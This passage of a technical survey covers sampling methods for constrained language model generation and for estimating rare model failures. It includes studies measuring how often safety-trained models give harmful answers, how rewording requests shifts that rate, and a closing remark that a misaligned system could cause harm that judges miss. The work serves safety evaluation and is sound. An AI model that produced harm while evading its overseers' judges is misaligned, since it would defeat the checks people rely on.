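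Weighting alone achieved so little because typically none of the 20 sentences drawn from GPT2-large had anything like the right tree. The median likelihood of a single plain draw was about 10⁻⁷⁷. Importance sampling with 20 particles raised this to about 10⁻⁴¹, which is still negligible, because it could only favor the least bad of the 20 sentences. With the second proposal, the median for a single draw was already about 3 in a million, and six particles were usually enough to include a good sentence. Xefteri and colleagues found that using more than six improved F1 only slightly.

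### A perfect likelihood and an imperfect parse

After weighting, the median likelihood with the second proposal was above 0.999 for GPT2-large, but F1 was 91 with importance sampling and 94 with sequential Monte Carlo. If the tagger were always right, nearly every sentence would have the target tree and F1 would be close to 100.

Part of the gap comes from using the median, which ignores how bad the worse half of the sentences are. Xefteri and colleagues chose the median because a single likelihood of zero would make the average log-likelihood minus infinity. The rest of the gap probably comes from disagreement between two imperfect parsers, the tagger used to weight the sentences and the Berkeley Neural Parser used to score them. Choosing the sentence with the highest φ also favours sentences that the tagger mistakenly scores too high.

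The two measures rank the samplers differently. For Llama without a prompt, importance sampling had a median likelihood of about 0.76 and sequential Monte Carlo only about 0.001, yet sequential Monte Carlo had the higher F1. An independent parser gives a better evaluation here than the likelihood, which the methods were built to raise. However, the parser also produced the target trees, so it can make the same mistake in both the target and the evaluation.

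Xefteri and colleagues conclude that their method does not make the text less fluent, which they measure by the language model's own log-probability. Their results for GPT2-large support this, as the average log-probability rose from −52.6 for plain draws to −48.0 for the best method. For the prompted Llama, however, it fell from −23.1 to −30.4, which makes a typical sentence about 1,400 times less probable. This loss is not negligible, although some loss is unavoidable if a requirement rules out the model's most probable sentences.

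### Does the vocabulary restriction cause false zeros?

The second proposal also produced repetitive text. For each tree, Xefteri and colleagues divided the number of distinct words in the generated sentences by the total number of words. With GPT2-large, this ratio was about 0.90 when the language model was the proposal, and between 0.53 and 0.56 with the part-of-speech proposal. They attribute the drop to q's restricted vocabulary. Weighting and resampling hardly changed the ratio, as we would expect, because they can't add words that the proposal didn't generate.

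The 0.90 is not a fair target, though. Most of those sentences had the wrong tree, and the true posterior may well be less varied than the prior. If the tree requires the "there" of "There is always a chance", only one word will do. Nobody knows the posterior's own ratio, so we can't tell how much of the fall is an error. (With Llama, the ratio fell to between 0.71 and 0.75 under importance sampling but stayed near 0.88 under sequential Monte Carlo. Xefteri and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

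A more serious problem would be a vocabulary so restricted that it breaks the support condition. The tagger and GPT-2 both use a softmax, so the posterior gives every sentence of the right length a nonzero probability. A treebank from 1993 can't contain a word like "smartphone". If q gives zero probability to words that never appear in the treebank with a given part of speech, it wrongly gives zero to every sentence containing "smartphone".

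*Smoothing*, which reserves a little probability for unseen combinations, would prevent this. Xefteri and colleagues don't mention smoothing the bigram model, and their description of a restricted vocabulary suggests that they may not have. If they didn't, the method converges to a posterior over sentences made of treebank words. That might be a good result for a user who wants one sensible sentence, but a bad one for a researcher who wants to know what GPT-2 would write given the tree.

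We could test the condition directly on their data by computing Q for the 301 human-written sentences from which the trees came. If Q were zero for any of these sentences with positive posterior probability, that would prove that the condition fails. Drawing a tenth of the particles from the language model would restore the condition, but for trees like these, those particles would almost never be useful, because the language model alone almost never produces a sentence that matches the tree.

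### Sampling from a mask without testing every token

Parts of speech suit one kind of requirement, whereas local masking works for any hard constraint that we can check on an unfinished string. However, local masking normally tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. Clever data structures make this fast for a grammar, but it is usually impractical to call an arbitrary program, such as a chemistry checker, more than 100,000 times per token.

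Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of these calls with *adaptive rejection sampling*. Their program draws a token from the language model and tests it. If the token fails, the program removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the distribution that masking would give. Parys and colleagues applied the same idea to whole strings.

To correct masked samples, we multiply the weight at each step by A(x), the total probability of the allowed tokens, but we can't compute A(x) after testing only a few tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo still works if we replace each A(x) with an independent random estimate whose average is A(x). The number of failed draws gives some information about A(x), since a small A(x) tends to cause more of them. Lipkin and colleagues derive an unbiased estimate, because the obvious choice, 1 divided by the number of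 draws, is biased.

After the first token passes, the program keeps it as the output and continues drawing from everything it has not yet rejected, including that token, until a second draw passes. Let r be the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first pass, and n the number of rejections in both rounds together. The estimate is

Â = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

For the toy forecast that has to end in "today", take the step after "Rain", where A is 0.1. Three sequences of draws are possible:

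| Draws | Probability | r | n | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow (rejected), today, today | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| today, tomorrow (rejected), today | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| today, today | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, as it should be. The individual estimates are noisy, so each toy draw now adds 0.34 to the effective sample size, compared with 0.40 when we know A exactly.

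The average number of rejections in the first round is the sum, over the forbidden tokens, of p(t)/(p(t) + A), where A is the total probability of the allowed tokens. A forbidden token adds much to this sum only if its probability is comparable to A or larger. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.01 and one forbidden token has the other 0.99, ordinary rejection sampling needs 100 draws on average, while the adaptive version rejects the forbidden token at most once and then succeeds. In the experiments, the adaptive version typically tested two or three tokens per step. It needs fewer tests when the language model already tends to follow the constraint, so it runs faster with better models.

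Lipkin and colleagues could feasibly run full masking on only one of their five tasks, which was to write strings that match a complicated pattern. Adaptive sampling was about 50 times faster on that task, taking 0.13 seconds per string instead of 6.91, with no loss of accuracy.

They also compared two versions of sequential Monte Carlo with the same target. One draws tokens from the language model and discards particles that break the constraint. The other uses adaptive sampling to build the constraint into the proposal. The table gives accuracy (drug-likeness for molecules), with seconds per example in brackets.

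| Task | Language model alone | Masked, one draw | Language model as proposal, 10 particles | Masked proposal, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.53 (0.8) | 0.57 (1.1) | 0.60 (2.9) | 0.61 (5.3) |
| JSON | 0.68 (2.4) | 0.78 (3.8) | 0.87 (6.3) | 0.90 (10.5) |
| Goal inference | 0.03 (1.1) | 0.18 (0.8) | 0.48 (3.2) | 0.53 (2.6) |
| Molecules | 0.15 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.6) | 0.55 (2.0) | 0.57 (1.5) |
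| Patterns | 0.57 (0.10) | 0.99 (0.13) | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.99 (0.36) |

The masked proposal used half as many particles and matched or beat the other one on every task, though only the difference on patterns is large compared with the uncertainty. On SQL and JSON it took longer despite using fewer particles, so it was not clearly more efficient at these settings. Lipkin and colleagues also varied the number of particles, and report that across these runs the masked proposal reached higher accuracy in less time on all five tasks.

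Weighting raised accuracy over a single masked draw on SQL, JSON and goal inference, but not on the other two tasks. The pattern task left almost no room for improvement, because accuracy there only means matching the pattern, and a single masked draw already does that 99% of the time. This measure of accuracy doesn't show whether the strings are sampled in the right proportions.

### Looking ahead within a token budget

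A mask, however fast, does not account for what is likely to come later, and a text can reach its maximum length before it is valid.

Dang and colleagues deal with these two problems one at a time. They express the constraint as a *finite automaton*, a diagram of states connected by arrows labelled with tokens, where a string is valid if it leads from the start to an accepting state. Before generation begins, their program computes whether some continuation ends in an accepting state, for each state and each number of tokens left. It uses the same dynamic programming that made n-gram models tractable, but each table entry is yes or no instead of a probability. The mask then forbids every token after which the text could not be completed within the token limit.

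The test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a limit of 128 tokens, on 1,000 requests that the model had to answer with a function call in JSON, such as a call to look up the weather in New York. Sequential Monte Carlo with ordinary local masking produced valid output 95.3% of the time with 4 particles and 95.4% with 16. With the new mask, all outputs were valid. The new mask slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for ordinary masking, so the guarantee added little time.

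The new mask still does not distinguish a likely completion from a nearly impossible one. Doing so requires the expected future likelihood ψ*, which is intractable for a transformer. Dang and colleagues compute it exactly for a simpler model that approximates the transformer. They draw two million samples from the language model and use them to train a *hidden Markov model*, whose only memory is its current state, one of a fixed number of hidden states. Because this memory is limited, the table can now hold probabilities. Drawing the samples takes about two hours on one H100 processor, and training takes between 12 minutes and 3 hours, depending on the number of hidden states.

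If h is the hidden Markov model's next-token probability given that the finished string will be valid, the proposal is

Q(t | x) ∝ p(t | x)^w · h(t | x, valid)^(1−w)

where the user tunes w between 0 and 1. This is a compromise between the language model and the conditioned hidden Markov model, and it stays a compromise even if the hidden Markov model is perfect. For the toy forecast with w = ½ and a perfect copy of the language model, "Rain" has probability 0.8 under p and 0.31 under h. The proposal gives it 57%. Each draw then adds 0.78 to the effective sample size, about twice as much as with masking.

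We could do better in this idealised case by multiplying p(t | x) by the hidden Markov model's probability that the string will end up valid after t, which gives exactly 31%. Dang and colleagues also use that probability, as the shaping function in their keyword experiment. They use it to decide which beginnings to copy, and use the formula above to choose the tokens.

On the JSON function calls, accuracy with local masking was 68.2% for 2 particles and 69.7% for 16. With the largest hidden Markov model, which has 16,384 states, it was 69.2% and 71.6%. Four particles with this proposal (70.5%) were more accurate than sixteen with local masking, but each token took 10.2 times as long as in unconstrained generation. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, the four particles take more than twice as long as the sixteen. With a hidden Markov model of 1,024 states, each token took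 only 3.1 times as long as in unconstrained generation, and accuracy with 16 particles was 71.5%, just 0.1 percentage points lower than with the largest model.

For SQL queries, Dang and colleagues measured how often the query returned the right result on 500 test questions:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask with token budget | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
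| Hidden Markov model added | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the differences between rows are small by comparison. With eight particles, the hidden Markov model improved on the low-compute mask by only 0.1 points. With one particle it did worst, because weighting can't correct the proposal's mistakes when there is only one particle.

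The third task was to write a sentence of at most 32 tokens containing three to five given words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". Looking ahead should matter more here, because almost any beginning can still lead to a sentence containing "snow". A mask therefore rules out almost no tokens until the limit is near, and then it has to force in the missing words. Dang and colleagues used GPT2-large and scored the sentences by their overlap with human-written ones. With the same number of particles, using the hidden Markov model both as part of the proposal and as the shaping function did clearly better than local masking.

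Unlike the budget mask, the hidden Markov model can introduce false zeros. Because h is a factor of Q, a token with probability zero under the hidden Markov model also has probability zero under Q for any w below 1. A token that never occurs in the two million training samples could end up with probability zero unless the training procedure prevents it, and Dang and colleagues don't discuss this. They write that reweighting corrects any mismatch between the proposal and the target, but this is true only where the proposal is positive. Adding a tiny constant to each of the hidden Markov model's token probabilities and rescaling would remove this source of zeros with almost no downside.

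### Keeping the language model as the proposal

McCurdy and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this. They kept a small language model, Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters, as the proposal and still raised its accuracy from 58% with one particle to 98% with eight. The best earlier result on the same task was 96%, from a model 140 times as large.

The task was to write a tutor's turn in a conversation with a learner of English, using one of five grammar points. The parser's check of the finished turn is the hard constraint. The shaping function is a simple text search, different for each grammar point, that looks for clues while the model is writing. For "enjoy" followed by an -ing form, the search lowers a penalty once the word "enjoy" appears. Both the check and the search are hand-written and require no training.

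The difference in Z explains the apparent contradiction. The language model is useless as a proposal when the typical likelihood is 10⁻⁷⁷, as it was for the syntax trees. But a detailed prompt had already made the grammar point common, so a single draw contained it about half the time and 1/Z was only about 2. A better proposal could improve little on that, and building one could introduce false zeros.

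The clues still helped. As a baseline, McCurdy and colleagues drew complete turns from the same model with the same prompt and applied only the final check:

| Particles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 36.0% | 46.4% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 91.2% |

With eight particles, the method using clues and resampling scored 98%, against 82% for the baseline. The comparison isn't quite even, because the two methods already differ with one particle (58% against 36%), when there are no other particles to choose from. This may be partly because a turn that fails the final check counts as a failure in the baseline, even if the separate language model that judged the results would have accepted it.

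The baseline also improves more slowly with additional draws than it would if all draws were independent and equally likely to pass. If each draw passed with probability 0.36, at least one of eight would pass 97% of the time. Presumably, some of the 25 conversation topics are much harder than others, and the model's Z for those topics is far below the average.

McCurdy and colleagues also restricted the vocabulary to about 3,400 word forms that beginners know, which lowered accuracy with eight particles only to 94%. This restriction is part of the requirement, so a sentence with a harder word has zero posterior probability and there is no false zero. In the syntax experiment, the proposal shrank the vocabulary as a side effect, while the stated target stayed the same.

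A second experiment allows a rough comparison with an informed proposal. Llama 3.1 8B had to use up to six grammar points in a single turn. Earlier researchers had used FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, to guide each token with trained classifiers, and had taken a single draw. By McCurdy and colleagues' scoring, this produced 69.1% of the required constructions on average. Sequential Monte Carlo with the language model as proposal produced 67.5% with four particles, 71.6% with eight and 78.1% with thirty-two. The single guided draw thus did about as well as four to eight particles, but it needed labelled examples for each grammar point, whereas GPT-5.4 wrote most of the checks for the particle method. A language model also rated the turns from 1 to 5. It gave those from thirty-two particles 4.5 for correct grammar and 3.0 for richness of content, and the classifier-guided ones 2.8 and 4.3.

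McCurdy and colleagues return the particle with the largest weight, and their accuracy figures describe that particle. It isn't a sample from the posterior, which would require picking a particle at random in proportion to its weight, and it isn't necessarily the most probable string. In the previous section's toy run of sequential Monte Carlo, the final weights were 0.4 for each of two rain forecasts and 0.225 for each of eight sunny ones. Picking the largest weight returns "Rain today", although the sunny forecasts have 69% of the total weight. The rain forecasts have larger individual weights only because the shaping function had scored them too low.

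The 98% measures how often the method finds an acceptable string, but not whether the strings follow the language model's own preferences among acceptable ones. This won't matter to a learner who needs just one sentence with "enjoy cycling" in it. McCurdy and colleagues suggest using better proposals to reduce the number of particles, and mention adaptive rejection sampling, which they have not yet built in. It would help most with the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote only 60 words per minute with 32 particles, while they estimate that learners read 70 to 90.

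### When the likelihood is another language model

In all these experiments the second factor was a constraint or a tagger, but it can also be a second language model, or the same model with another prompt. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The target multiplies each whole completion's probabilities under the two prompts, so it should favour physicists who also wrote books.

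A natural proposal multiplies the two next-token probabilities at every step and rescales, but it has the same fault as local masking. Both prompts make "a" a likely next word, so this method gives too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". For 200 completions, Chan and colleagues compared the token-by-token product and the whole-string product with the probabilities after a prompt that explicitly asks for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-string product and 0.09 for the token-by-token product.

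They therefore use the token-by-token rule only as a proposal and correct it with weights and resampling. They also consider targets that take the smaller, the larger or the average of the two probabilities, and build each proposal from the same rule as its target, which satisfies the support condition. A proposal based on the product would violate that condition for the average, because it gives zero probability to any string that only one of the two models can produce.

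With ten particles, combining two prompts or two models usually gave higher accuracy than using the better one alone on tasks such as writing SQL queries and sorting words, but not on multiple-choice questions. For the product and the minimum, runs that came closer to the target mostly had higher accuracy, consistent with what Loula and colleagues reported for constraints. This was not true for the average, because a sample from an equal mixture of two models is right as often as the two models are on average. Even a perfect sampler would therefore be no more accurate than the better model.

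## Estimating the normalising constant itself: how likely is a rare output?

For a hard constraint, Z is the probability that the unsteered model produces an output that satisfies the constraint. If φ is 1 for answers that reveal a customer's address and 0 for all others, Z is the probability of a leak. The average importance weight, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z, so the weights used to steer generation can also be used to estimate the probability of rare failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) explain why very small probabilities matter in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million messages could happen 2,500 times a day.

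With N independent draws from the model, the relative standard error of the estimate of Z is √((1 − Z)/(ZN)). When Z is small, a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/Z draws, enough to see the event about 100 times. If Z is one in a million, that is 100 million draws.

The toy example has an event about this rare, since all ten forecasts in a bulletin end in "today" with probability 0.26¹⁰, or 1.4 in a million. Plain sampling therefore needs about 71 million bulletins. With only 10,000, the estimate is zero 98.6% of the time, and an event a thousand times rarer would also nearly always give an estimate of zero.

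### Why equal weights are ideal

A proposal that makes the event common can save most of these draws. Let r be the probability of the event under the proposal. Let v be the variance of the weights among event strings, divided by the square of their average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* derives a formula equivalent to

(relative error)² = (1 − r + v) / (rN)

For the bulletin, this gives:

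| Proposal | r | v | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.0000014 | 0 | 71 million |
| Always writes "today" | 1 | 10,100 | 1 million |
| Makes every wanted bulletin 71,000 times as likely | 0.1 | 0 | 900 |

The third proposal misses the event nine times out of ten, yet it needs only about a thousandth as many draws as the second. If a proposal makes every event string c times as likely, every hit has weight 1/c, so the estimate varies only with the number of hits. The second proposal always hits, but its weights are very uneven because it produces rain too often.

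### From random inputs to random outputs

Early work on language models looked for rare *inputs*. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* is about estimating the probability that a randomly drawn input leads to an output with some property, such as one for which a "catastrophe detector" predicts large-scale harm. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested methods for this on small transformers that always output their most probable next token, with one particular token as the target. Some of their methods used importance sampling with proposals that favoured promising inputs. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), such searches often find no input that produces the target when the target is very rare, so the estimate is zero.

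Later studies fix the input and estimate how often the model's randomness produces a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training and used a judge model to score the answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each.

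They sample from a modified copy of the tested model that gives harmful answers more often. At every token they can mix in some of the original model's probabilities, so that the copy never gives zero probability to an answer the original could produce. With 1,000 weighted draws per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also saved samples when they measured flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions, especially where these were rare.

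The plain estimates are a weak check on small probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 draws contain no harmful answer, and the comparison leaves out requests for which this happened. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and above, but much weaker evidence for smaller ones. One of the paper's estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling.

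Small changes in wording also often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get round the safety training. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was 14% for one of the rewordings and zero for the original wording. The original's estimate was zero because the sample contained no harmful answer, so the true probability could still be above zero.

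They predict the risk from new requests using F, the fraction of tested requests whose estimated probability is below some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests has a probability above the threshold is then 1 − Fⁿ, which is 63% for F = 0.99 and n = 100. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the other 70% well. But the split was random, so different wordings of one request could appear in both groups, and requests from real users may differ more.

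### Hard-to-read children's stories

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated how often TinyStories-8M produces a harmless failure, a story that is very hard to read. The model has 8 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. They scored reading difficulty using the length of words and sentences.

Their proposals multiply the model's probability by exp(−λf(y)), where f is the score and λ takes several values, some favouring high scores and some low. This is the potential that Korbak and colleagues build from a reward. To sample from these distributions, Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain that cuts the current story at some point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. They then pool the samples. If a share α_k of them comes from the distribution with λ_k, the weight of a story is

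w(y) = 1 / (the sum, over all k, of α_k exp(−λ_k f(y)) / Z_k)

The model's own probability p(y) has cancelled. The constants Z_k are unknown, so the method estimates them all together from the pooled samples.

In the toy example, if half of the forecasts come from the prior and half from the soft posterior, whose potential is 9 for "today" and 1 for "tomorrow", with Z = 3.08, then 51% of the pooled forecasts end in "today". Each of these has weight 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 9/3.08) = 0.51, so the estimated prior probability of "today" is 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. "Rain today" and "Sun today" get the same weight because the weight depends only on the score. This design therefore gives nearly equal weights, which is the ideal, within any narrow range of scores. However, successive samples from a chain resemble each other, and the chain may take very long to reach some kinds of text.

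Dorman and colleagues gave this method and plain sampling about 400 million tokens each. Few or none of the 4.2 million plain stories had extreme scores, while the weighted samples reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. One failure was a story in which a character's name repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigns such text quite a high probability.

The extreme estimates are rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some estimates changed by nearly 100%, and they describe the estimates as likely to be the right order of magnitude. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which proposes a competing method, reports that the chains never produced events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

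That paper uses a retrained copy of the model as its proposal. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 draws from the GPT-2 proposal, the 95th-percentile error was still a factor of about 16 on average.

To check such small probabilities, the researchers chose events in which a given token appears somewhere in the text. They sampled texts from the model in the usual way and, for each one, added up the probability the model assigned to the token at every position, stopping if the token appeared. Averaged over all the texts the model could generate, this sum equals the probability of the event, so it can be estimated even from a sample in which the token never appears.

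### Reducing the variance after sampling

Re and colleagues extend this idea to any event. For each next token, the model computes the probabilities of all the tokens it could have chosen, and plain sampling uses only the one it drew. Their estimator uses the rest. It needs a shaping function ψ, a guess at the probability that an unfinished string will end in the event. (They call it a potential.) The estimate from one string is

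ψ(empty string) + the sum, over each prefix x of the string, of (the average of ψ after the next token − ψ(x))

When the next token ends the string, φ replaces ψ. The differences in ψ along a string add up to φ(y) − ψ(empty string), so replacing each difference with its average over the next token does not change the expected total. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any ψ.

For toy forecasts that end in "today", with the EOS step counted as part of the second word, a single draw gives these estimates:

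| Shaping function | Starts with "Rain" | Starts with "Sun" | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.192 |
| ψ = 0 for unfinished strings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.102 |
| ψ = 0.2 for "Rain", 0.8 for "Sun" | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.006 |
| Exact ψ* | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

The estimate averages 0.26 in every row. In the third row, ψ is wrong for both words, but the variance is still 30 times smaller than with plain sampling. A bad enough ψ can increase the variance, so Re and colleagues also describe a version that blends their estimate with the plain one in the best proportion.

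The method works well for rare phrases, because the model can compute the probability that a phrase starting at a given position will be completed. Re and colleagues estimated the frequencies of thousands of phrases in GPT-2's output. For half of the phrases whose variance they could measure well enough, they needed at most 1.3% of the computation plain sampling would take for the same precision. With 4,000 samples, their method could estimate the frequency of each phrase on their list with seven or more tokens, though none of these phrases appeared in four million plain samples.

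The gain was much smaller for Dorman and colleagues' readability scores. Re and colleagues repeated that experiment with 6.68 million generations and learned ψ from features such as the number of words and sentences so far. To avoid bias, they applied each learned ψ only to samples it had not been trained on. The median variance across 64 ranges of scores fell by 12%, about the same reduction as 900,000 extra generations would give. The calculation took several hundred core-hours on ordinary processors. Generating the extra stories may well have taken less computation with a model as small as TinyStories-8M, but would not with a large model.

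A better ψ can't remove the variance that comes from the proposal. Re and colleagues prove that with draws from Q, even the exact ψ* gives zero variance only if Q is the language model itself. The support condition also becomes stricter, because the corrections have to average out over *all* strings, including those outside the event. The toy proposal that always writes "today" is valid for ordinary importance sampling, but it can't produce "tomorrow", so combining it with the exact ψ* would give an estimate of 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.07.

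### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

In risk estimation, a false zero means that the proposal can never produce some kind of failure, so Ẑ understates the risk. If a top-p cut-off removes "Sun" from the proposal for the toy bulletin, Ẑ is 0.08¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion. The true probability is about 130,000 times higher, but the weights are again equal and don't reveal the error.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that, even without exact zeros, the effective sample size can stay high while the proposal misses whole groups of failures. Failures this rare are also unlikely to turn up in plain samples from the original model, so comparing the importance sampling estimate with one from plain samples doesn't help.

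Common measures of accuracy can also hide the problem. Under squared relative error, (Ẑ/Z − 1)², an estimate of zero scores 1 and an estimate of three times the true value scores 4, so a method that always estimates zero can look better than one that cautiously overestimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore propose other measures.

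Liu and colleagues leave the model's probabilities unchanged. They sort unfinished texts into groups by how likely a failure seems, then give each group about the same number of copies while keeping its total weight. Suppose eight of ten toy forecasts start with "Rain" and two with "Sun", each with weight 0.1, and the probability of failure is 0.1 after "Rain" and 0.9 after "Sun". They would continue with five of each, weighing 0.16 and 0.04, so the expected estimate is 5 × 0.1 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.26. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. They can also reuse the samples if the definition of a failure changes, whereas a proposal built for the old definition might not cover the new one. The method can still miss a failure if no sample contains the early words that lead to it.

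### What an estimate can certify

Importance sampling can give a lower bound on a risk. Ẑ is never negative, and its average is at most Z, even if the proposal can't produce some of the outputs that contribute to Z. By Markov's inequality, Ẑ is at least 20 times Z in at most 5% of experiments, so we can be 95% confident that Z is above Ẑ/20. This bound holds for any proposal, provided the weights are exact and the number of draws is fixed in advance.

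Importance sampling gives no comparable upper limit on the risk unless the proposal is guaranteed to cover every kind of failure. With plain sampling, if n independent draws contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/n, which is three in a million for a million draws. If only 100,000 of the million draws come from the original model and the rest from a proposal, the limit for failures that the proposal can't produce is thirty in a million.

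Both kinds of limit apply to what the judge labels a failure. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that really fails once in a million answers will appear to fail about 100 times as often. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harm, φ is zero for those answers, and no proposal can correct for this. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harm that judges don't detect.

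The limits also hold only for the prompt and sampling settings tested, and the tests so far used short outputs. Dorman and colleagues' stories were 100 tokens long, and the token events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* covered at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before answering. An AI agent may write thousands of tokens before doing any damage, and the weight of its output would be a product of thousands of ratios.
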